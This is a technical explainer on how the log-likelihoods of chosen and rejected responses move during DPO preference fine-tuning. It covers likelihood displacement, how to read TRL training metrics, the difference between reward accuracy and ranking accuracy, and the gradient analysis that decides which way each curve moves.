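# Reading the log-likelihood curves of chosen and rejected responses during preference fine-tuning

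## What the two curves show, and why the training loss does not fix their direction

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. The better response is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*, and together they form a preference pair. Before this stage, the model has already learned from a very large body of general text and, usually, from a smaller set of good example answers. Developers use comparisons partly because picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one.

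The labels once came mainly from people, but in most popular datasets they now come from other models. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the example of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025. For both, a large model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote the chosen responses, and a very small one, Qwen 3 0.6B, wrote the rejected ones.

During preference fine-tuning, the probability the model gives to each response in a pair is easy to record and plot against the training step. Sometimes the chosen curve rises and the rejected curve falls, as one would expect. But quite often both rise, or both fall, while the training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) falls as usual.

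### The log-likelihood of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

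The product of a hundred token probabilities is usually tiny, so people take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the log-likelihood of the response. It is never above zero, and for anything longer than a few words it is usually a large negative number. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.30, has a log-likelihood of about −120. Because the response already exists as text, one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in it, and no sampling is needed.

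Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of those responses, so the log-likelihood rises as the loss falls. In preference fine-tuning, a falling loss does not guarantee a rising log-likelihood, which is why the curves are worth plotting.

Training normally starts with two copies of the SFT model. It updates one, the *policy*, and keeps the other, the *reference model*, frozen as a record of where the policy began.

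### The DPO loss, the implicit reward and the margin

Much of the work on these curves concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For one pair, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l (the letters stand for winner and loser), the loss is

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

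Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. Each of the two inner logarithms is a log-ratio, the change in that response's log-likelihood since training began. The developer chooses the positive constant β, which sets how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to the reference model. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when the bracket is zero, and it approaches zero as the bracket grows.

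β times the log-ratio of a response has a name of its own, the *implicit reward*. The term is a leftover from the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first trained a separate model to score responses and then trained the language model to earn high scores. In DPO no separate scorer exists. A positive implicit reward means only that the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model.

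The *margin* is the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The raw margin is computed from the policy alone. The margin relative to the reference model is the policy's raw margin minus the reference model's, and it is the bracketed term in the loss. Because the reference model never changes, the two margins differ by a constant for any given pair, so their curves have the same shape but start at different heights.

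The relative margin starts at zero because the policy and the reference model are initially the same, as Sasaki and Sato note in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). According to *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a positive value later in training means that the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has grown since the start. Both papers multiply the margin by β before reporting it, which matters when comparing their figures with unscaled margins.

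### Why the level drops out of the loss

Suppose training adds the same amount, k, to both log-likelihoods. Both log-ratios then change by k. The loss depends only on the difference between them, so k cancels, whether it is +15 or −20. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this *likelihood underdetermination* in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

The property comes from the assumptions behind DPO. Rafailov and colleagues started from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. They then showed that a response's reward equals β times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Z(x) is a sum over all possible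 responses, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation. It cancels in the difference between two rewards, which makes DPO practical but also removes the only quantity that relates the two responses to everything else the model might write.

Rafailov and colleagues discussed this looseness and had a reason not to worry about it, because rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy. Guo and colleagues trace the problem to applying that theory to a finite dataset. If training compared every possible response with every other, the loss would fix all the differences between log-ratios, and only one overall level would then make the probabilities sum to one. But a real dataset has only a few responses for each prompt, often just two. The rest are never compared, so their probabilities can go up or down to accommodate whatever level the pair ends at.

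*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that most preference losses in use at the time shared this property with DPO. They specify how the margin should change, but not how the log-likelihood of each response should change.

### Three runs that end at the same loss

In this example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −120 and the rejected response −118, so it slightly favours the rejected response. Three hypothetical training runs start from this point, with β set to 0.1.

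| | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | Raw margin | Relative margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −118 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Split | −116 | −124 | +0.4, −0.6 | 8 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both rise | −105 | −113 | +1.5, +0.5 | 8 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −140 | −148 | −2.0, −3.0 | 8 | 10 | 0.313 |

Each run gains 10 in margin. Multiplying by β gives 1, and −log σ(1) is 0.313, so all three runs end with the same loss and look equally successful by that measure. The size of the next update doesn't distinguish them either. DPO weights each pair by σ of minus β times the relative margin, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 at the end of all three runs. As the margin grows further, this weight shrinks towards zero, so once a pair is well separated, the loss does very little to raise the likelihood of a chosen response that has become less likely.

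Yet the three models differ greatly. The chosen response has become about 55 times more likely (e⁴) in the split run, about 3.3 million times more likely in the run where both curves rise, and about 485 million times less likely in the run where both fall. The change per token is much smaller. If the response is 100 tokens long, its typical token had a probability of 0.30 at the start and now has 0.31, 0.35 or 0.25, respectively.

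For a single pair, the loss fixes the gap between the two log-likelihoods, given the reference model's log-likelihoods for the same responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that there is a threshold loss at which the policy stops favouring the rejected response. Here the threshold is 0.598, and all three runs are well below it. The loss therefore determines which response the policy now makes more likely, but not how likely either response is.

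### The three patterns and likelihood displacement

The row labels in the table name the three ways in which a margin can grow:

- **Split**: the chosen log-likelihood holds or rises while the rejected one falls.
- **Both rise**: both go up, the chosen one by more.
- **Both fall**: both go down, the rejected one by more.

If the chosen response fell while the rejected one rose, the margin would shrink. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, distinguish the same three patterns and regard the split, where the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, as the natural goal after SFT, though not the best outcome in every case. A developer wants the chosen response to become more likely if it is a strong model's answer or a correct proof, but if both responses are middling samples from a half-trained model, it is much less clear what should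 happen to either, as Yuan and colleagues concede. A rise in both can also be worse than a fall in both, for instance when the rejected response is a harmful answer the developer wanted to make less likely.

*Likelihood displacement* is a fall in the log-likelihood of chosen responses while the preference loss goes down. The term comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as a case where both the loss and the average log-likelihood of chosen responses over the dataset are lower after training than before. The paper applies the same test to single pairs, and many pairs can show displacement even when the dataset's average rises. For a single pair whose own loss has gone down, displacement is the same as "both fall", because a lower loss means the margin grew, so the rejected response must have fallen further than the chosen one.

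This behaviour was unexpected. Rafailov and colleagues described the DPO gradient as intuitively raising the likelihood of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. This describes its two terms fairly when they are taken separately, but both act on the same parameters, so a step that lowers the likelihood of one response can also lower that of the other. In early 2024, *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* already called the decline in likelihood of all responses under DPO "well-observed", and suggested that the cause might be adjusting relative rather than absolute rewards. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that report the decline.

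Real runs match the arithmetic of the table quite closely. Yuan and colleagues trained on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, and show one run in which both log-likelihoods trend upwards and another in which both trend downwards, with the margin widening in each. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) provides a clearer example, using Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on human comparisons of chatbot answers. The paper tests IPO, a variant of DPO with a finite target for the margin, and its own method, Gate-DPO, which weakens the push against rejected responses that are already improbable. The margin grew by 8.48 under both IPO and one configuration of Gate-DPO, but the chosen response's log-likelihood fell by 0.95 under IPO and rose by 1.17 under Gate-DPO. Plain DPO increased the margin by much more, 14.45, while lowering the chosen response's log-likelihood by 11.90 and the rejected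 one's by 26.35. These results come from one small model and one dataset, so they are little evidence of how common each pattern is, but they show that the same margin gain can occur whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely.

A single run can show more than one pattern. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of a vision-language model under standard DPO. The chosen reward rose briefly and then declined steadily to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. They call this likelihood displacement, but it does not meet the before-and-after definition, because a reward of +2 means the chosen response is still more likely than under the reference model. The run is a split when judged by its endpoints, although both curves are falling in its later part, so it is safer to state which stretch of training a name describes.

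### Where the rest of the probability is

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. So if both responses in a pair become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses, and the reverse happens if both become more likely.

For a long response, the lost probability is tiny in absolute terms. A log-likelihood of −120 is a probability of about 10^−52, and losing all of it would have no noticeable effect. But probabilities also sum to one at each token position, where the shifts are much larger. When the typical token of the chosen response drops from 0.30 to 0.25, the other tokens at that position gain 0.05 in total, and each of them starts a different continuation. These continuations may be harmless rewordings of the chosen answer or answers that mean the opposite, and the two curves look the same in either case.

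The margin shows whether training is separating the chosen and rejected responses, but only plotting their log-likelihoods separately shows how each one changes to produce that separation. It is less clear how much these changes matter to the finished model. Lambert, writing about the case where both log-likelihoods fall, says that the exact impact in practice is not well known.

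## Recording the curves and measuring the separation

Comparing two points on a curve requires scoring the same pairs in the same way at both points. The values that training software prints during a run usually don't meet this condition, because each one averages over whichever pairs were in the last few batches. Scoring a fixed set of pairs separately takes little compute, because the responses already exist and don't have to be sampled.

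### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred pairs and keep them fixed.
2. Score every pair with the reference model before the first update.
3. Score the same pairs with the policy at regular steps, ideally more often near the start.
4. For each pair and each step, save both log-likelihoods and both token counts, as well as any averages.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) used a similar procedure in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They trained small open models on 5,000 preference examples and picked 500 of those examples as a probe set. They scored the probe set every 25 updates, or once per 100 examples, since each update used four examples.

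Their 500 examples came from the training data, and they used prompts from the test set only as an additional check. Training pairs show what the updates do to the responses they act on directly, while held-out pairs, which the model never trains on, show how much of that effect carries over to new text. A model can learn to separate its training pairs by memorising them, especially if training passes over the data several times, and only held-out pairs reveal this. If there is room for just one set, it should be the held-out one, but adding a fixed sample of training pairs makes it possible to compare the two.

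The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest change that matters. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 1.8 with 500. Comparisons between two steps of the same run are more precise than that, because both use the same pairs.

The score before the first update records the reference model's raw margin for each pair, which matters a great deal later. It also tests the set-up, because the policy's scores should still match the reference model's, apart from rounding. If they don't, the usual causes are mismatched prompt templates, the wrong reference checkpoint, or dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network) left on for one of the models.

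After that, measuring only at the end would miss changes such as the brief rise in the chosen reward before its long decline in the vision-language run described earlier. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that analysing a single step is often enough for SFT, but that DPO requires following how the influence of many updates accumulates within and across passes over the data. Frequent scoring takes little storage, since 500 pairs at 40 checkpoints produce only 20,000 short rows.

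### Which tokens to count

The sum should include the tokens of the response but not those of the prompt. Including the prompt is an easy mistake to miss because it doesn't affect the margin. Both responses follow the same prompt, so its log-likelihood adds the same amount to each and cancels in the difference, but it still shifts the separate curves. If training raised the prompt's log-likelihood from −300 to −280, both curves would rise by 20 even if neither response had become more likely, and the plot would look like a case of "both rise". The sum should also include the token that ends each response, because the model produces that exact response only if it stops there.

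Long responses may also be scored only in part. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for preference fine-tuning, limits each sequence to 1,024 tokens by default and cuts off the end of anything longer, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *DPO Trainer*. The limit includes the prompt, so a 900-token prompt leaves only 124 tokens for the response. If two solutions to a maths problem differ mainly in their last lines, the part that earned one of them its label may be missing. It's best to count the truncated pairs and either raise the limit or exclude those pairs at every step.

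### What the usual logs contain

TRL records the following values during training, and also during evaluation if the developer supplies held-out pairs.

| Metric | Average of | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | Log-likelihood of the response under the policy | Raw |
| `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected` | Implicit reward of the response | Relative to the reference model, times β |
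| `rewards/margins` | Chosen implicit reward minus rejected implicit reward | Relative to the reference model, times β |
| `rewards/accuracies` | Pairs whose chosen implicit reward is the higher one, counted as 1 and the rest as 0 | A share between 0 and 1 |

TRL's default settings don't produce the curves that the procedure calls for. TRL logs a value every ten steps, with eight pairs per step on each device, so on a single device each point covers a different set of 80 pairs. Evaluation on held-out pairs (`eval_strategy`) and evaluation before the first step (`eval_on_start`) are both off. Even with both on, the log contains only averages, so the developer has to save the values for individual pairs separately.

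The values logged as `logps/chosen` must be sums over the tokens of each chosen response, averaged over pairs. Hugging Face describes the metric as the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the chosen response, which sounds like an average per token. But a model card on AlphaNeural, a site that hosts models, lists a value of −1,201.92 at step 10, and no sensible model gives its average token a probability of e^−1202. Between steps 10 and 40 of the same log, `logps/chosen` rose by 25.04 and `rewards/chosen` by 2.50, a tenth as much. Since the implicit reward is β times the change in the summed log-likelihood, this ratio fits a sum with β at 0.1.

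This check is worth running on any unfamiliar log. Dividing a reward by β gives the change in log-likelihood since the start of training, and subtracting that change from the current log-likelihood gives the reference model's log-likelihood. Twinkle, another training library, also records the reference model's log-likelihoods in its *DPOMetric*, so the subtraction is unnecessary there.

The main metrics in the sample output of Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* include rewards and a margin but no raw log-likelihoods. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the chosen and rejected rewards. In the sample, the rewards are 0.053621 and 0.032152, which differ by 0.021469, but the printed margin is 0.002147, a tenth of that. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 a second time would explain the discrepancy. The printed loss of 0.684 is consistent with the larger margin.

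Readers of the plots have similar trouble. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a newcomer reports a chosen reward of +15 and a rejected reward of −35 and asks what the numbers mean, since they can't be probabilities. With TRL's default β of 0.1, the chosen response gained 150 in log-likelihood and the rejected one lost 350. Published figures can be unclear too. *InfoPO* (2025) describes a chosen "likelihood" that drops below zero under DPO. A log-likelihood is never above zero, so the plot presumably shows a change relative to the reference model. An axis label should therefore state whether the values are raw or relative, summed or per token, and whether they include β.

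### Responses of different lengths

Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-likelihood of −200, while the rejected response has 100 tokens and a log-likelihood of −120. The rejected response is far more likely by total log-likelihood, and the raw margin is −80. But the chosen response has the higher average per token, at −1.0 compared with −1.2. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.37 for the chosen response and 0.30 for the rejected one.

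Both results are correct. The sum is the log of the probability that the model would write exactly this response, and longer texts are nearly always less probable. The per-token average describes how well the model predicts the text token by token. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, measures confidence by the per-token average, while Ren and Sutherland plot sums. The DPO loss depends on sums, so they are the natural choice for following the training objective, but per-token values are better for comparing responses of unequal length. Saving the token counts makes it possible to compute either one later.

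Subtracting the reference model's score removes the difference in starting level, but length still affects the result. If a chosen response has 100 tokens, a rejected one has 300, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the chosen response's total log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. The relative margin grows by 10, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the log-probability of every token fell by the same amount.

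Differences of this size occur in practice. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trains models to absorb new facts and builds preference pairs from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts. In 98 to 99.5% of those pairs, the rejected response was longer, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 on average. With data like this, plotting per-token scores is the quickest way to see whether a widening margin reflects more than length.

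### When one pair moves the average

If the chosen response gains 2 in log-likelihood in nine of ten held-out pairs and loses 40 in the tenth, the mean change is −2.2 and the averaged curve goes down. If the loss also went down, the dataset as a whole would count as a case of likelihood displacement, even though nine of the ten chosen responses had become more likely.

The median change here is +2, which describes most of the pairs but doesn't show the one that collapsed. That pair may be the most interesting in the set, its label may be wrong, or the response may be very long, since small changes to many tokens can lower a long response's log-likelihood by 40. A good plot shows the median along with, say, the 10th and 90th percentiles. It also helps to report the share of pairs in which the two curves split, both rise, or both fall. These statistics have to be computed from per-pair values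 because they can't be recovered from logged means.

In the run logged on the AlphaNeural model card, the average reward margin on the validation pairs rose from 1.28 to 1.33 between steps 40 and 50, but the validation loss also rose, from 0.484 to 0.514. A pair's loss falls when its margin grows, so some pairs' margins must have shrunk, adding more loss than the other pairs removed. The log doesn't have enough information to identify those pairs.

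*DPO-Shift* (2025) plots the distribution of test-set log-likelihoods before and after DPO. The peak nearest zero, where most responses had been, shrank dramatically as responses spread to other parts of the range, and the average fell for both chosen and rejected responses. The distribution is much more informative than a mean, but it doesn't show how each response moved. To see that, one can plot each response as a point, with its starting log-likelihood on one axis and its current one on the other.

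### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

*Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive margin relative to the reference model, and *ranking accuracy* is the share with a positive raw margin. The same pair can count as correct under one measure and incorrect under the other.

Suppose a pair has a raw margin of −30 under the reference model, meaning the rejected response is far more probable, and training adds 10. The relative margin is now +10, so the pair counts as correct in reward accuracy, but the raw margin is still −20, so it counts as wrong in ranking accuracy. The policy still assigns the rejected response about 485 million times the probability of the chosen one. The reverse can also happen: a pair whose raw margin falls from +30 to +20 counts as wrong in reward accuracy but correct in ranking accuracy.

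TRL's `rewards/accuracies` is reward accuracy. It can climb very fast because every relative margin starts at zero, so the smallest gain is enough for a pair to count. In the model card's log it had reached 84% by step 10. At step 40 it was 83%, while the average raw margin, calculated from the two log-likelihood columns, was about −382, compared with about −395 under the reference model. The negative average does not prove that most pairs were ranked wrongly, because the chosen responses in that dataset may just be much longer. But the log also does not show that the policy now gave the better response the higher probability in five cases out of six, which a reader who saw only the accuracy column could easily conclude.

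Reward accuracy is the right measure of whether training has moved pairs in the labelled direction, while ranking accuracy describes the current policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, which brought the distinction to wide attention, treats ranking accuracy as more important in practice because people sample text from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

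It doesn't follow that a wrong ranking is a failure of training. The paper derives what perfect optimisation would do to a pair if a share α of all raters preferred the chosen response:

raw margin of the best policy = raw margin of the reference model + (1/β) × log( α / (1 − α) )

If three quarters of raters prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the added term is log 3 divided by 0.1, or about 11. Even after perfect training, the pair that began at −30 would end at −19, still in the wrong order. If 99.9% of raters agreed, the added term would be about 69 and the order would flip. A smaller β also makes a flip easier. IPO can reach zero loss and still leave such a pair in the wrong order if its target margin is too small.

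In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study policies whose raw margin is better than the reference model's but still negative. They call this region the "undesirable solution space" and argue that DPO can get stuck in it. This can happen because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, so the push weakens as the raw margin approaches zero, where the order would change. For the pair in the example, the weight has fallen to 0.047 by the time the raw margin reaches zero.

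Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback have different objectives for pairs the reference model ranks badly enough. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which holds for either method under perfect optimisation, whatever the reference margin. They accept that reinforcement learning would also leave such a pair in the wrong order, as the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. The methods differ more clearly in their data. DPO usually trains on one label per pair, which makes a single vote indistinguishable from a unanimous preference. The formula has no finite optimum for a unanimous preference, so the final margin depends largely on when training stops.

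### Measured ranking accuracies

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (May 2024), Angelica Chen and six colleagues scored open models of the time, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on random samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Only some of the models had been through preference fine-tuning. The table gives the range across fourteen models for four of the datasets, once with summed log-likelihoods and once with per-token averages.

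| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Ranking accuracy, summed | Ranking accuracy, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | Crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Votes on Reddit | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
| Alpaca Farm, validation set | Several human raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |

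The summed scores do worse than guessing (50%) on all three human datasets, partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total. On the Reddit data, switching to per-token scores adds roughly 20 points. But even the per-token scores are close to chance on the human datasets, so length explains only part of the result. The paper also points out that nobody knows how to sample text from per-token scores, so they don't correspond to anything the model would do.

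The full tables include two models measured before and after DPO, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B. DPO changed their summed ranking accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on every dataset. This alone doesn't show that DPO fails on its own training pairs, because the models may not have trained on these datasets, and the training data for many of the models in the tables is undocumented.

Angelica Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each. They sorted a sample of 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the policy now did. The loss fell steadily, but in the Pythia run they highlight, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly were ranked correctly by the step with the lowest validation loss. Most of the gain in margin came from pairs that started in the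 right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

Their explanation is the starting position. The threshold loss is −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-likelihood for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. For the pair that starts at −30, with β at 0.1, the loss must drop from 0.693 to 0.049 before the order changes. A gain of 10 lowers it to 0.313, which looks like a healthy improvement on a loss curve even though the order is still wrong. A developer can find the hard pairs before training by computing c for every pair. In HH-RLHF, the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, and the easy pairs generally had a clearly better chosen response.

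The gap between this and the ideal is less certain. Because Alpaca Farm includes several votes per pair, the researchers could estimate the accuracy that perfect optimisation would reach. For Zephyr 7B after DPO, the median estimate was 99%, while the measured accuracy was 42%. They didn't know the β of every model, so they took the median over five values from 0.01 to 10. They also had to assume a small share of disagreement when all raters agreed, to keep the formula finite. The estimate therefore depends heavily on unmeasured quantities.

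The paper also compares ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, answers to 500 training prompts, and GPT-4 as the judge. Early in DPO training, the two measures rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the coefficient on the reference model's term in the loss and found that the two measures moved together when it was high. They speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

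All of these percentages are for models from 2024 or earlier, and the training runs used a single dataset. The paper expressly does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model could score well by learning to classify other people's answers and still write badly.

Later work has mostly built on the result. *FocalPO* (2025) responds to it with a loss that concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. *AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy as its main measure of training, on the grounds that win rates take too much computation to measure throughout a run. It repeats the claim that ranking accuracy predicts performance as long as the policy stays within a certain KL divergence (a measure of how far its output distribution has moved), but the 2024 experiments measured how far the weights had moved.

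*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three possible responses and a model with one adjustable parameter. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so it has no errors to overcome. The single parameter can't raise the best response without lowering the second best. If the data contains enough comparisons between the second best and the worst, DPO fits those comparisons and ranks the best response last. The problem disappears when the data contains equal numbers of each comparison. So a bad reference model is only one possible cause of wrong rankings, although a model with billions of parameters is much less constrained than this one.

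*Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two models, and the one with the lower DPO loss has the worse win rate against the original model (0.54 compared with 0.67). This is partly because the starting margins affect the loss and the win rate differently.

### What to score besides the pair

The chosen and rejected responses are two texts out of an enormous number, and scoring a few others at the same steps helps to find out where lost probability went. Ren and Sutherland provide a good model for this too. For each of their 500 probe prompts they prepared several further texts:

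- **Paraphrases** of the chosen response and of the rejected one, written by ChatGPT. Some kept the meaning, others the format.
- **Unrelated responses**, which answer a different prompt. They took some from the training set and some from the test set.
- **Text that is no answer at all**, such as a random English sentence, or the words of the chosen response in random order.

The paraphrases show whether a change affects the content of an answer or only its exact wording. The unrelated and scrambled texts serve as a baseline, because a drop that also affects them has little to do with the preference. A developer should generate these texts once, before training, and keep them fixed, like the pairs. This applies even when training samples new responses, because an average over changing texts can move while the log-likelihood of each text stays the same.

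It is also useful to track the model's own most likely output, but this term covers several measurements. One is to have the reference model write an answer by always taking the most likely next token (greedy decoding), then score that fixed text throughout the run. Another is to have the current policy write a new greedy answer at each checkpoint, which shows its current output, but the text changes from one point to the next. Ren and Sutherland instead fed the model the chosen response and recorded the probability of the most likely token at each position. This needs no extra generation and shows how concentrated the model's predictions are, but these tokens don't necessarily form a readable answer. Mouiche and Bahi also tracked the most likely output, and in the DPO run described earlier it gained 5.85 while both responses in the pair lost likelihood.

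Entropy measures the same concentration across the whole vocabulary. At each position, it is the sum of −p log p over all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. TRL already logs the average entropy over the tokens that count towards the loss, along with the share of positions at which the model's most likely token matches the one in the chosen response.

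## Which way the curves move, and what decides it

The loss determines the gap between the two log-likelihoods but not whether each one rises or falls. A short calculation for one pair and one small update explains most of that movement. It depends on how hard the loss pushes each log-likelihood, how strongly each one reacts to changes in the model, and how similar those reactions are.

### One small update

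The gradient of a response's log-likelihood is a list with one entry for each parameter (a number that training can change). Each entry is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as that parameter increases. Let g_w be the gradient for the chosen response and g_l the gradient for the rejected one.

The norm of a gradient, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A response whose gradient has a large norm can gain or lose a lot of log-likelihood from a small change to the model. The inner product of the two gradients, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When it is positive, a small step in the direction that raises one response's log-likelihood fastest also raises the other's.

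Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the loss depends on the model only through the two log-likelihoods, that direction is

d_w × g_w − d_l × g_l

The number d_w is the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-likelihood rises, and d_l is the rate at which the loss falls as the rejected log-likelihood falls. They measure how strongly the loss pushes the chosen log-likelihood up and the rejected one down. Chen and colleagues (2026) call them incentive coefficients.

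The learning rate η sets the length of the step. For a small step, the change in a log-likelihood is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters:

change in chosen ≈ η × ( d_w ‖g_w‖² − d_l ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

change in rejected ≈ η × ( d_w ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − d_l ‖g_l‖² )

In the first line, d_w ‖g_w‖² is the effect of pushing the chosen response up, which never lowers its log-likelihood. The other term is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down. If the inner product is positive, this side effect pushes the chosen response down too, and if it is larger than the first term, the chosen response's log-likelihood falls overall. Similarly, in the second line, a positive inner product means that pushing the chosen response up counteracts the downward push on the rejected one.

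Yuan and colleagues named this dependence *gradient entanglement*. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the corresponding expression under DPO for the chosen response's probability instead of its log-likelihood. The change in probability is the change in log-likelihood multiplied by the current probability, which is positive, so both move in the same direction.

In DPO the two pushes are equal:

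d_w = d_l = β × σ( −β × relative margin )

This is β times the weight that DPO gives the pair. The two pushes shrink together as the margin grows, which slows both curves but doesn't reverse either one. β and the reference model affect the update only through this shared factor, so in a single step on a single pair, changing either can alter how fast the curves move but not their direction.

### The three cases under DPO

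Because the pushes are equal, each curve's direction depends on how the inner product compares with the two squared norms. Yuan and colleagues list the cases as follows.

| Inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | Chosen | Rejected | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls | Split |
| Larger than ‖g_w‖², smaller than ‖g_l‖² | Falls | Falls | Both fall |
| Larger than ‖g_l‖², smaller than ‖g_w‖² | Rises | Rises | Both rise |

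The inner product can't be larger than both squared norms, so the table has no row for that case. It is at most the product of the two norms, which lies between the two squares. A small DPO step on one pair therefore cannot both lower the log-likelihood of the chosen response and raise that of the rejected one.

Subtracting the second change from the first gives the change in the margin, which under DPO is η × d_w × ‖g_w − g_l‖². The squared term is never negative, so the margin grows in all three cases unless the two gradients are identical. This is why the loss can fall whichever way the log-likelihoods move.

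The cases are easier to picture with ρ, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when raising one response tends to lower the other. If ρ is zero or negative, the side effects are absent or helpful, and the curves split. If ρ is positive, DPO splits the curves only when the larger norm is less than 1/ρ times the smaller. The larger norm can therefore exceed the smaller by up to about 25% when ρ is 0.8, but only about 11% when ρ is 0.9.

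Outside that range, both curves fall if the rejected response has the larger gradient and rise if the chosen response does.

### The disentanglement band

Other losses push the two responses by different amounts. Chen and colleagues worked out how unequal the pushes must be to produce a split. When ρ is positive, the condition is

ρ × ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖ ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ (1/ρ) × ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖

They call this range the *disentanglement band*. Below it, the push on the chosen response is too weak to overcome the side effect, so both curves fall. Above it, the push is strong enough to raise the rejected curve too.

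The upper end of the band is 1/ρ² times the lower end, so the band's width on a logarithmic scale is 2|log ρ|. When ρ is 0.5, the ratio of the pushes can vary by a factor of 4 and still produce a split. At 0.9 the factor is 1.23, and at 0.99 it is 1.02.

Suppose the chosen gradient has norm 2, the rejected gradient has norm 3, and ρ is 0.8. The squared norms are 4 and 9, and the inner product is 0.8 × 2 × 3 = 4.8. The norm ratio is 1.5, so the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. In the table, d_l is fixed at 1 and d_w varies. The table omits the factor η, which multiplies every change.

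| d_w / d_l | Position | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in DPO) | Below the band | 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 | 4.8 − 9 = −4.2 | +3.4 |
| 1.5 | Inside | 6 − 4.8 = +1.2 | 7.2 − 9 = −1.8 | +3.0 |
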